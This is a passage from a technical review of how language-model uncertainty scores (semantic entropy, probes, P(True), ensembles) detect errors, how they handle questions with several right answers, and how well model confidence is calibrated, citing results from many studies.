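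In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) classified errors by how the model produced them rather than by agreement. They asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model produces the answer, and measured how much the output distribution changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated, meaning that it depended on something the model had learned about that person. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" illustrates this kind of error, because text about Obama often mentions Chicago. They classed the other errors as unassociated.

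They then tested how well various scores separated each type of error from correct answers. For the agreement score, they used five samples per question and 200 questions of each type.

| Score (AUROC) | LLaMA, associated errors | LLaMA, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
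| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

These labels may still partly overlap with entropy, because a distribution concentrated on one answer can change more when the model loses access to the name. But nobody compared samples to assign them, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.84 is better evidence than the gap Darshan and colleagues found.

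A single AUROC for all errors would hide this difference, because it averages the AUROCs for each type, weighted by how common the type is. LLaMA made 7,381 unassociated errors and 1,406 associated ones, so agreement would score about 0.80 overall. Associated errors are also more common on the subjects users are likely to ask about. Among the people with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of LLaMA's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated ones. Among those with the fewest views, the figures were 1% and 94%.

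Popular misconceptions are another source of stable errors. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions written to elicit them, and Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it in *The Confidence Manifold* to compare several scores. For Qwen2-7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 and token entropy 0.52. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, reached 0.94. Across the four models in this comparison, semantic entropy scored 0.55 to 0.60 and the probes 0.80 to 0.94. On three datasets without deliberate misconceptions, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2-7B, about as good as the signal from the internal activations.

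However, the design favours the probes. Cho and colleagues fed the models ready-made right and wrong answers and read the activations, so the probes never had to judge answers the models had produced. The design may also be unfair to semantic entropy, which normally gives one score per question and so can't rank a right answer above a wrong one to the same question. The low score fits the other evidence, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

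In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested sixteen models on multiple-choice questions. They varied the prompt, for example by shuffling the options, and counted an answer as consistent if two randomly chosen versions gave the same choice at least 80% of the time. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, Llama2-13B-Chat's accuracy stayed close to 35% across versions, yet the model changed its answer on about 60% of the questions. Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent, while far more of the answers on Med-HALT varied.

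Ganesh and colleagues then tested four detection scores, including entropy, on three benchmarks. For each of the twelve combinations, they tested whether the models' average scores differed between right and wrong answers, and between consistent and inconsistent ones. The difference was statistically significant in eleven cases for consistency and six for correctness. They conclude that these methods detect consistency, not correctness. That is too strong, because three of the four scores did differ significantly between right and wrong answers on each of two benchmarks. None did on the third, TruthfulQA, where the errors mostly repeat. The tests also used averages from only sixteen models and don't measure how well a score would sort individual answers.

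An error already in a long answer can make the model produce later errors more consistently. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) computed semantic entropy for false claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models. It was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first one in a run, even though the follow-on claims were nearly four times as common. For instance, a model that has already invented a person's birthplace may have little uncertainty left about which city to name for their school. Chakrabarti compared false claims only with each other, so the result doesn't show how well semantic entropy separates follow-on errors from true claims.

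### "Just unsupervised clustering"

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most uncertainty methods for language models are "just unsupervised clustering". A clustering algorithm sorts unlabelled data into groups. An analyst can check that the groups are compact and well separated, but this doesn't show that they correspond to anything real. Semantic entropy sorts answers in the same way and measures how concentrated they are. More samples, a better entailment model or a correction for unseen meanings would improve the estimate of agreement, but none adds information about whether the answer is true.

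The practical danger is that repeated errors make up a larger share of the errors left after filtering. Suppose 84 of 100 errors are arbitrary and 16 are repeated, and a filter catches 80% of the arbitrary errors but only 20% of the repeated ones. About 30 errors get through, and 43% of them are repeated, up from 16% before filtering. Users will also trust these errors more because they have passed a check. Chen and colleagues argue that average scores such as AUROC hide this problem because easy cases dominate them.

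Hoche and colleagues hold that low entropy correctly reflects the model's confidence, so one could defend the measure by attributing the error to the model. Chen and colleagues reply that researchers evaluate these measures against correct answers, and so already treat them as measures of truth. This is a fair criticism of how researchers present their results, but not of the measure itself.

The argument is weaker for P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true, which is computed without grouping samples. Chen and colleagues count it as implicit clustering because the model's activations fall into separate regions for high and low P(True). But P(True) is computed from those activations, so some separation is expected. Chen and colleagues don't apply the argument to token entropy, groups of separately trained models, or classifiers trained on correctness labels.

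They propose fixing evaluation by reporting the share of errors a detector catches while raising false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. This would show whether a detector is usable as an alarm, but a detector could score well by catching only arbitrary errors with very high entropy. Cheang and colleagues address the problem more directly by proposing to report results separately for associated and unassociated errors.

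The main reply to Chen and colleagues is that arbitrary errors are common and worth catching. In Cheang and colleagues' test, five out of six of LLaMA's errors were unassociated, and even a simple agreement score detected these with an AUROC of 0.84. Chen and colleagues answer that filtering out most of the obvious failures is not enough in medicine or law. Both points hold if a system can reject an answer because its entropy is high, but needs a reason besides low entropy to accept one.

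### Other ways to catch repeated errors

Semantic energy is the cheapest alternative for someone who already has the samples. Ma and colleagues start from the fact that the softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Two tokens with logits of 12 and 10 get probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do two tokens with logits of 22 and 20. They treat a higher level as a sign that the model has had more training on similar material. For a group $C$ of answers with the same meaning, out of $n$ samples in total, the score is

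$$U(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in C}\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{t=1}^{N_s} -z(s_t)$$

where $N_s$ is the number of tokens in answer $s$ and $z(s_t)$ is the logit of its token $t$. A lower score means less uncertainty.

Semantic energy scored an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67 on the unanimous answers, where semantic entropy is always zero and therefore scores 0.50. That is a weak signal, but it takes almost no extra computation. It requires the raw logits, so it can't be used through commercial interfaces that return only log-probabilities. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the usual training loss doesn't determine the scale of the logits, so the signal depends on side effects of how developers initialise and regularise a model. Anyone who uses it should therefore retest it on each new model.

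Probes also take little compute, since they need only one pass through the model, but they require labelled answers and access to the activations. Cho and colleagues found that comparing an answer's activations with the average for right answers and the average for wrong ones worked as well as a trained classifier. With GPT-2, 25 labelled examples gave 90% of the AUROC obtained with the full dataset, so few labels may be enough.

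Probes are difficult to use on new kinds of questions. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets at once raised these averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models, but hardly helped the older GPT-2 models. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) likewise concludes that probes are mainly useful for the task they were trained on.

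It is also unclear whether probes catch repeated errors at all. On the models for which Cho and colleagues compared probes with semantic entropy, their probes scored up to 0.94 on misconceptions. Cheang and colleagues' best probe scored 0.69 on associated errors, even though its training data included 1,000 of them. Cheang and colleagues' result is the better guide to practice because they tested answers that the models themselves gave. The false answers in TruthfulQA may also share features that wrong names and dates do not.

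Li and colleagues tried to make the model repeat fewer errors. They tested two methods: fine-tuning it on several wordings of each correct answer, and training it to prefer a list of varied wordings to a repetitive one. The right answers mostly kept their meaning, while the wrong ones became more likely to differ from each other. At a threshold that let through 80% of right answers, the first method reduced the share of wrong answers that semantic entropy missed from 33.7% to 19.0% on one dataset and from 30.3% to 22.4% on another. This is a rare case in which deliberately raising entropy strengthened its link to errors.

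The gains over ordinary fine-tuning on single answers are smaller. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.732 to 0.803 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.805 with varied wordings. Fine-tuning on varied wordings also lowered LLaMA's accuracy on TriviaQA from 69% to 61%, and new errors that are easy to detect can raise the AUROC by themselves. This objection doesn't apply to the preference method, which left LLaMA's accuracy on all three datasets about the same or slightly higher and raised its AUROC by 0.04 to 0.07. On one dataset, however, ordinary fine-tuning did equally well, and for Mistral the changes were close to zero. The method also requires retraining, which users of a commercial model usually can't do.

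A second model is a more promising check, because models often repeat different errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B consistently repeated an error. The paper also describes a probe that reads a second model's activations while that model processes the first model's answer. This probe detected repeated errors better than a probe on the first model, on both familiar and new kinds of questions.

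Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, combine several models into one score by adding their average semantic entropy to a measure of how far their answer distributions differ. With equal weights, the score for $K$ models is

$$U = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} H(p_i) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)$$

where $p_i$ is model $i$'s distribution over meanings and $\bar p$ is the average of these distributions. If one model always answers Sydney and another always answers Canberra, both have zero entropy, but each is 0.69 nats from the average, so the score is 0.69. If both always answer Sydney, the score is zero and the error stays hidden.

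On 200 TriviaQA questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.772 with three models, compared with 0.687 for their average semantic entropy. With two models, the figures were 0.683 and 0.670. But the better ranking didn't lead to better decisions about which answers to keep. When the three-model system kept only the 80% of answers with the lowest uncertainty, 39.4% of them were right with either score. The case for a second model is good but not yet strong, because this test is too small to be conclusive and the 9.6% figure comes from one pair of models.

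One answer from a second model of similar size takes less compute than nine more samples from the first. *Verify when Uncertain* proposes to save compute by consulting the second model only when agreement among the first model's answers is moderate. That makes sense for borderline cases, but it skips the check when the first model gives the same wrong answer every time.

Only outside sources can reveal an error that all the models share. On two benchmarks, Ganesh and colleagues gave their models passages from Wikipedia, and more of the answers became consistently right. Some errors that had been repeated began to vary, because different wordings of a question retrieved different passages. The researchers treat this variation as a new source of inconsistency, but it also makes those errors easier to detect by sampling.

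Chen and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into individual claims and checking each one against search results, databases or, for logical claims, a proof checker. This takes more work per answer than the other methods and depends on finding a reliable source. A system with a limited budget could reject high-entropy answers immediately and use its searches to check the stable answers it would otherwise accept unchecked.

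## Questions with more than one right answer

A system that rejects every high-entropy answer will also reject correct answers when a question has more than one. If a user asks for one component of the fire triangle, heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. If a model's samples are split evenly among the three, their semantic entropy is the highest possible for three groups, even though every sample is correct.

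The spread in a model's answers can have two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and filling them could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself and would remain even if the model had no such gaps. As Liang and colleagues report, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021) stress that the boundary between the two depends on how the problem is set up, including what information is available. In their example, two classes that overlap on one measured feature may separate once someone measures a second, in which case the uncertainty that looked irreducible was reducible.

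The question "Who won the championship in 2024?" is underspecified because the answer depends on the sport, and the uncertainty disappears once the user names it. The fire-triangle question is already clear, and no clarification would leave just one right answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) matches each situation to a different response. A system should look up the answer or decline if the model lacks knowledge, offer alternatives if several answers are right, and ask the user if the question is underspecified. An entropy value alone isn't enough to choose among these responses.

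### Why entropy works with one right answer

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain when entropy can stand in for epistemic uncertainty. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution over answers, grouped by meaning, and $p$ the model's distribution. They define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two and give each of its two parts a name:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(p^*,p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

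If only one answer $y^*$ is right, $H(p^*)$ is zero and the epistemic part is $-\ln p(y^*)$, the surprisal of the right answer. High entropy then implies high epistemic uncertainty, because no answer, including the right one, has a high probability when the distribution is spread out. With three possible answers and an entropy of at least 1 nat, no answer can have a probability above 0.55, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least $-\ln 0.55 = 0.60$ nats, whichever answer is right.

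Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. At 0.10 nats, one answer must have a probability of about 0.98 or more. If that answer is right, the epistemic uncertainty is at most 0.02 nats. If it is wrong, as in the earlier example of Sydney and Canberra, the epistemic uncertainty is at least 3.9 nats. Entropy can't distinguish the two cases, but confident errors are so costly that a model with a low average loss can't make many of them. Let $\gamma$ be the lowest probability that the top answer can have when the entropy is at most $\delta$, and $\bar{\mathcal L}$ the model's average surprisal at the right answer. Then

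$$\Pr(\mathrm{EU} \le -\ln\gamma \mid H(p)\le\delta) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{\bar{\mathcal L}}{-\ln(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(H(p)\le\delta)}$$

where EU is the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that the average loss is 0.5 nats and that 60% of the model's answers have an entropy of at most 0.10. At least 79% of those low-entropy answers must then be right. If the average loss rises to 2.35 nats, the bound falls to zero and guarantees nothing. The average has to come from the kind of question the system will face, so a good average on trivia gives no protection on a set of popular misconceptions, where models tend to repeat their errors.

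### Why entropy alone can't separate the two

When several answers may be right, no function of $p$ can recover the epistemic part. Tomov and colleagues prove this by taking any model distribution $p$ over $K$ answers and comparing two possible truths. In one, the true distribution is exactly $p$, so the KL divergence is zero. In the other, the only right answer is the one with the lowest probability under $p$. That probability is at most $1/K$, so the KL divergence is at least $\ln K$. Any score computed from $p$ is the same in both cases, although $p$ matches the truth exactly in one and is far from it in the other.

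Suppose that a model gives heat, fuel and oxygen probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The entropy is

$$-(0.35\ln 0.35 + 0.36\ln 0.36 + 0.29\ln 0.29) = 1.09 \text{ nats}$$

The epistemic uncertainty is zero if these are the true probabilities, and $-\ln 0.29 = 1.24$ nats if only the third answer is right.

Combining models doesn't solve the problem either. A common measure of epistemic uncertainty in an ensemble is mutual information, which is the entropy of the models' average distribution minus their average entropy. If three models are each certain of a different component, the mutual information is $\ln 3 = 1.10$ nats, its maximum. But their average gives each component a third of the probability, which is almost exactly the true distribution in this example. If the question had one right answer, the same disagreement would be a good reason to doubt the models.

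Entropy is hard to interpret when the user doesn't know how many answers are right. Tomov and colleagues note that if the user knows the true distribution is nearly uniform, entropy becomes informative again, but in the opposite direction, because low entropy then shows that the model is missing some of the answers. Researchers read high entropy as a warning in factual question answering and as a good sign in creative writing partly because they assume different true distributions for the two tasks.

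### How far the scores fell

The proof shows that a true distribution exists for which any such score fails, but not how often this happens on real questions. To measure this, Tomov and colleagues built a set of questions with known answer distributions. They took questions from two datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA, and had a language model rephrase each one to ask for exactly one answer. They then searched English Wikipedia for passages containing both a keyword from the question and a candidate answer, and a second model checked whether each passage stated the fact. They used each answer's share of the confirmed passages as its true probability. For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. Dropping questions with an answer that had no matches left 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

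The tests covered three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The score in the table is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher estimated uncertainty also has the higher KL divergence. As with AUROC, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. TriviaQA, which has one right answer per question, was the comparison dataset.

| Estimator, range over models | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
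|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the most likely response | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Probes on internal activations | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Mutual information across three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Iterative prompting puts a possible answer into the prompt and measures how much the model's output changes, on the theory that it will change less if the model has learned the answer. The method was designed for questions with several answers, but it did no better than semantic entropy.

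Tomov and colleagues describe the results as close to random, which is accurate for MAQA. On AmbigQA, the best scores are weak but clearly above guessing. The true distributions in AmbigQA are also less spread out, with an average entropy of 0.64 nats compared with 1.11 in MAQA. Scores fell steadily as the true entropy rose, and on the most ambiguous questions many became negatively correlated with epistemic uncertainty, as expected from the argument about nearly uniform distributions.

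The problem was worse in larger models. Between the 1-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. A small model often can't produce any of the right answers and its outputs vary, so its entropy still reflects missing knowledge, whereas a large model can produce more of them, so more of its entropy comes from the question having several right answers.

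### Do text counts give the true distribution?

These results depend on the assumption that an answer's frequency in text is its true probability. To check this, Tomov and colleagues used counts from two other corpora, RedPajama and the Pile, and got similar distributions and nearly the same scores. Allowing for sampling error in the counts lowered the scores further. Models also performed better on facts that appear together more often, which is some evidence that the counts reflect what models learn.

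The checks show that the counts are stable, but not that they are the right target. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown language models approach this distribution with unlimited data. A perfect text predictor would learn how people answer the question, which may differ from how often Wikipedia states each fact. There is also no reason a well-informed person should name fuel 36% of the time and oxygen 29%.

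The choice of target has a large effect on models that always give the same answer. One question in the dataset asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, and the counts give Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33. If a model answers Elsa every time, the KL divergence is about 0.9 nats, because Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to any right answer missing from the samples. That is above the 0.69 they use as a threshold for high epistemic uncertainty in some of their tests, even though the model is never wrong. This particularly affects the instruction-tuned models, whose entropy was zero on most of these questions.

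*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calculates exact probabilities instead of counting. It simulates peer review, loan defaults and covert data leaks by AI agents, with fixed rules that determine each outcome from a set of factors. The model reads a memo that omits some factors, and the exact probability of the outcome follows from the rules. One memo describes a paper with a 0.860 chance of acceptance. The benchmark measures the KL divergence between the exact probabilities and those a model reports. It doesn't test output entropy, but researchers could use the same method to repeat the test by Tomov and colleagues without relying on Wikipedia. The benchmark so far covers only yes-or-no outcomes, which are much simpler than open questions.

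### Entropy can still predict wrong answers

Most users want to know whether the answer they received is acceptable, not whether the model would give all acceptable answers in the right proportions. Goloburda and colleagues tested acceptability directly, using 539 sets of three questions built from MAQA. Each set had one question with a single right answer, one with several, and one with a crucial detail removed. For questions with several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", any right answer counted as correct.

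The score measures how much accuracy improves as a system discards its most uncertain answers. A score of 0 means no improvement over discarding answers at random, and 1 means the order is the best possible.

| Model | Semantic entropy, one right answer | Semantic entropy, several | Token entropy, one right answer | Token entropy, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.568 | 0.541 |
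| Gemma-3-12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.587 | 0.499 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.570 | 0.568 |

Goloburda and colleagues conclude that existing methods deteriorate when several answers are right. For semantic entropy, their figures show this clearly only for Gemma. Other methods deteriorated more. For Llama, the performance of semantic density, which measures how much probability lies near the model's main answer, fell from 0.741 to 0.528.

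Tomov and colleagues had tested the same three instruction-tuned models on questions from the same source, and semantic entropy scored only 0.53 to 0.55. The different target is the most likely explanation, although the studies also differ in their sampling and scoring. Entropy can still predict wrong answers because three right answers add at most 1.10 nats, while a model that has learned none of them can spread its answers over dozens of wrong ones. Entropy should be least useful for questions with many right answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports that MAQA's creators had also found entropy and agreement to be robust with several right answers, while the model's stated confidence got much worse.

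The number of right answers should in principle not affect P(True), because it measures only how likely the model thinks it is that the given answer is true. But in Goloburda and colleagues' test with several right answers, P(True) scored -0.04 for Llama, 0.04 for Gemma and 0.31 for Qwen. P(True) improves with model size, so it may work better for larger models, but these results give no reason to prefer it at 8 to 14 billion parameters.

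### Adding an ambiguity signal

If entropy means different things on different questions, an obvious remedy is to estimate how ambiguous each question is and adjust for it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a model to predict ambiguity and used its output $\hat a$, between 0 and 1, to combine two error predictors:

$$\hat c = (1-\hat a)\,E_u(x) + \hat a\,E_a(x)$$

Here $E_u$ is a predictor for unambiguous questions, $E_a$ is a predictor for ambiguous questions, and $x$ represents the uncertainty scores. For semantic entropy with Qwen3-14B, this method raised the score from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA, measured the same way as Goloburda and colleagues' scores.

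Information about ambiguity probably didn't cause most of this gain. The ambiguity model was weak, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.73, and when Staliūnaitė and colleagues replaced its predictions with the true labels, the scores fell to 0.471 and 0.673. They suggest that a continuous prediction is more useful than a yes-or-no label, but the model probably also passed on other information about errors. With iterative prompting on TriviaQA, predicted ambiguity raised the score from 0.204 to 0.568, while the true labels gave a score of 0.196.

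The same method helped less when it took all six uncertainty scores as input, raising the score from 0.555 to 0.571 on AmbigQA and from 0.787 to 0.795 on TriviaQA. With true labels, the figures were 0.575 and 0.788. Knowing whether a question is ambiguous therefore seems to add little to a good combination of scores. These small gains may also be overstated, because the researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used for the results.

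### Interpretations and clarifying questions

For underspecified questions, a system can examine the possible interpretations. In a method known as clarification ensembling, a model writes several clarified versions of the question and answers each one. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is

$$H(Y\mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[H(Y\mid x,c)\big]$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $x$ the original question and $c$ a clarification. Take the question of when the series *The Office* ended. If the model is sure of one year for the American version and of another for the British one, the entropy disappears once the version is fixed, so all of it came from the wording. If the answers still scatter, the method attributes what is left to missing knowledge.

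Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* that the answers can distort this estimate. A model with information about only one version may give the same year for both, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer two equivalent clarifications differently, which makes the question look ambiguous when it isn't. Their method instead groups the clarifications by meaning and computes the entropy of those groups, without generating any answers. In tests with three models on three datasets, its average AUROC for detecting ambiguous questions was 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that uses answers. It also used between a twenty-sixth and a quarter as many output tokens.

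The savings are more impressive than the accuracy, since a score of 0.633 is still weak for a detector. Nahum and colleagues state that the method also leaves out fully specified questions with several right answers. The fire-triangle question has one interpretation, so its entropy over interpretations is zero. Clarification ensembling gets this question wrong in a different way, because it would treat the remaining 1.09 nats of entropy as missing knowledge.

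A system that detects an underspecified question can ask the user what they meant. Models rarely do this unprompted. Of Goloburda and colleagues' 539 underspecified questions, Llama asked for clarification on 19, Qwen on 4 and Gemma on none. Asking each model how likely its answer was to be correct flagged these questions better than semantic entropy did for Qwen, slightly better for Gemma and much worse for Llama.

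In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect vague medical questions from a model's activations before it answers. The probes had AUROCs of 0.89 to 1.00, while semantic entropy scored 0.45 to 0.62 on the same questions. When a probe flagged a question, the researchers replaced it with a clear version to simulate a user's reply. This raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on average.

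Both results probably overstate what would happen in a clinic. A language model had rewritten clear exam questions to make them vague, using the same instructions each time, so a probe could succeed by recognising the style of the rewrites. On AmbigQA, where people had labelled naturally ambiguous questions, Staliūnaitė and colleagues' classifiers on internal activations reached only 0.71 to 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B. The accuracy test also contained only vague questions, so a system that always asked for clarification would have received the clear version of every question. The 9.5-point gain therefore shows the value of clarification, but not whether the probe can avoid asking for it unnecessarily.

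### Looking for knowledge beyond the output

The impossibility proof covers only scores computed from the output distribution. A model's activations could contain more information, and in the tests by Tomov and colleagues, probes did slightly better than semantic entropy on MAQA for most models. The probes were still weak, with scores of 0.56 to 0.65. But each was trained on only about 312 MAQA questions, so the result doesn't show that the information is absent.

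Tomov and colleagues recommend changing how models are trained, and cite work that trains them on several answers to the same question. If a model predicts two independent answers together, the first should change its prediction of the second only if the model hasn't fully learned the distribution of answers. A model that had learned the distribution for the fire triangle would keep the same probabilities after being shown that someone had answered heat, whereas a model with epistemic uncertainty about the answers would raise the probability of heat. The size of the change measures epistemic uncertainty, however many answers are right. Iterative prompting attempts a similar comparison without this training, so it can register a model's tendency to repeat suggestions as epistemic uncertainty. However, the training requires at least two independent answers to each question, and most text contains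 only one.

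## Calibration: whether confidence matches accuracy

Most of the detection tests so far measured whether a score ranks wrong answers above right ones. That is enough for choosing which answers to check first, but anyone deciding whether to act on a single answer needs the probability that it is right. A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches that probability so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

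### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers and $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average.

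The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in an answer and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

If answers with confidence $c$ are right with frequency $a$, their expected Brier score is $(c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$. The first term measures miscalibration. The second remains even if calibration is perfect, and it shrinks only if the model can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

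A model can be well calibrated without ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, and it can rank them well while being poorly calibrated. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time. If it reports 70% confidence in every answer, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score. If it reports 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is 0.29.

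A model's stated confidence can closely match its accuracy on average and still barely help identify its wrong answers. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence before solving mathematics problems. Its ECE was 0.023, among the lowest in their study, but its AUROC was 0.508, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

### Entropy and accuracy on two-option questions

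Entropy doesn't determine calibration. The table shows three invented models that answer questions with two options.

| Probabilities | Share right | Entropy (nats) | Average surprisal of the right answer | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90/10 | 90% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 99/1 | 70% | 0.06 | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The first two models are perfectly calibrated, although one has twice the entropy of the other. The third has the lowest entropy and the worst calibration.

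With two options, entropy determines the model's confidence in its top answer, so 0.06 nats always means 99% confidence. With more options, the same entropy can correspond to different confidence levels. For example, an entropy of 0.69 nats can come from two equally likely answers, or from one answer at 90% with the other 10% spread evenly over 40 alternatives.

In the calibrated rows, the entropy equals the average surprisal of the right answer. In the third row, the model's own probabilities imply an average surprisal of 0.06 nats, but the actual figure is 1.39. For a question with two options, where the model has confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, the actual average surprisal minus the entropy is $(c-a)\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$.

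### Why pretraining can calibrate meanings

Base models, which have had only pretraining, usually have well-calibrated next-token probabilities. This is enough to calibrate their answers to multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter, but each answer to an open question can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) explains why training on tokens can also calibrate a model over meanings.

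One study samples 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and groups them by meaning. The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group has the right answer. If 30 of the 50 answers mean Canberra, the confidence is 60%.

Suppose that a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where its semantic confidence is 70%. It could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every answer in the largest group, so that the group's total falls to 60%. On these questions, the average surprisal of the right answer would fall by

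$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} = 0.023 \text{ nats}$$

Pretraining minimises this loss, so a well-trained model should already have made the correction if it was easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss. They assume, rather than prove, that pretraining finds all the easy corrections, and they support this assumption with weaker theoretical results.

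A correction is easy only if the model can detect when to apply it. To make "Paris" answers less likely, the model must adjust its first token, which requires an estimate of how likely it is to end up answering Paris. The researchers say the model must "know" the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, but it doesn't need to identify the right answer.

This leads to three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Models trained with reinforcement learning or preference methods may not be, because those methods don't minimise cross-entropy. Chain-of-thought, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering, can also worsen calibration, because the model often can't predict its answer before it has reasoned.

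Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two mathematics and two factual datasets. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

Comparing three versions of Mistral-7B helped separate the effects of different training methods. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with cross-entropy, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, was much worse calibrated.

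Chain-of-thought made base models underconfident on mathematics. When such a model solves a problem 50 times, 30 solutions might reach the right answer while the other 20 give various wrong ones. The model's confidence in the right answer is then 60%, even though the most common answer is almost always right. Entropy over the final answers would therefore understate how reliable the model's majority vote is.

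The most direct test of the mechanism used a small add-on to the model trained to predict the model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three answer styles, calibration was better where the add-on predicted this distribution well. This supports the explanation, but the test covered only one model family and one set of school mathematics problems.

The theory covers only questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, with its popular misconceptions.

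Post-training can also cause overconfidence on ordinary questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but raised ECE by 13.1%. Using the chat template, the fixed text that marks the user's and the model's turns, added another 2.7%.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer, has a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and worsened its calibration. This kind of overconfidence accompanies a collapse in entropy.

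### Entropy calibration in long texts

Stories and articles have no single right answer, so they need another definition of calibration. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of its own text equals its average surprisal on human text:

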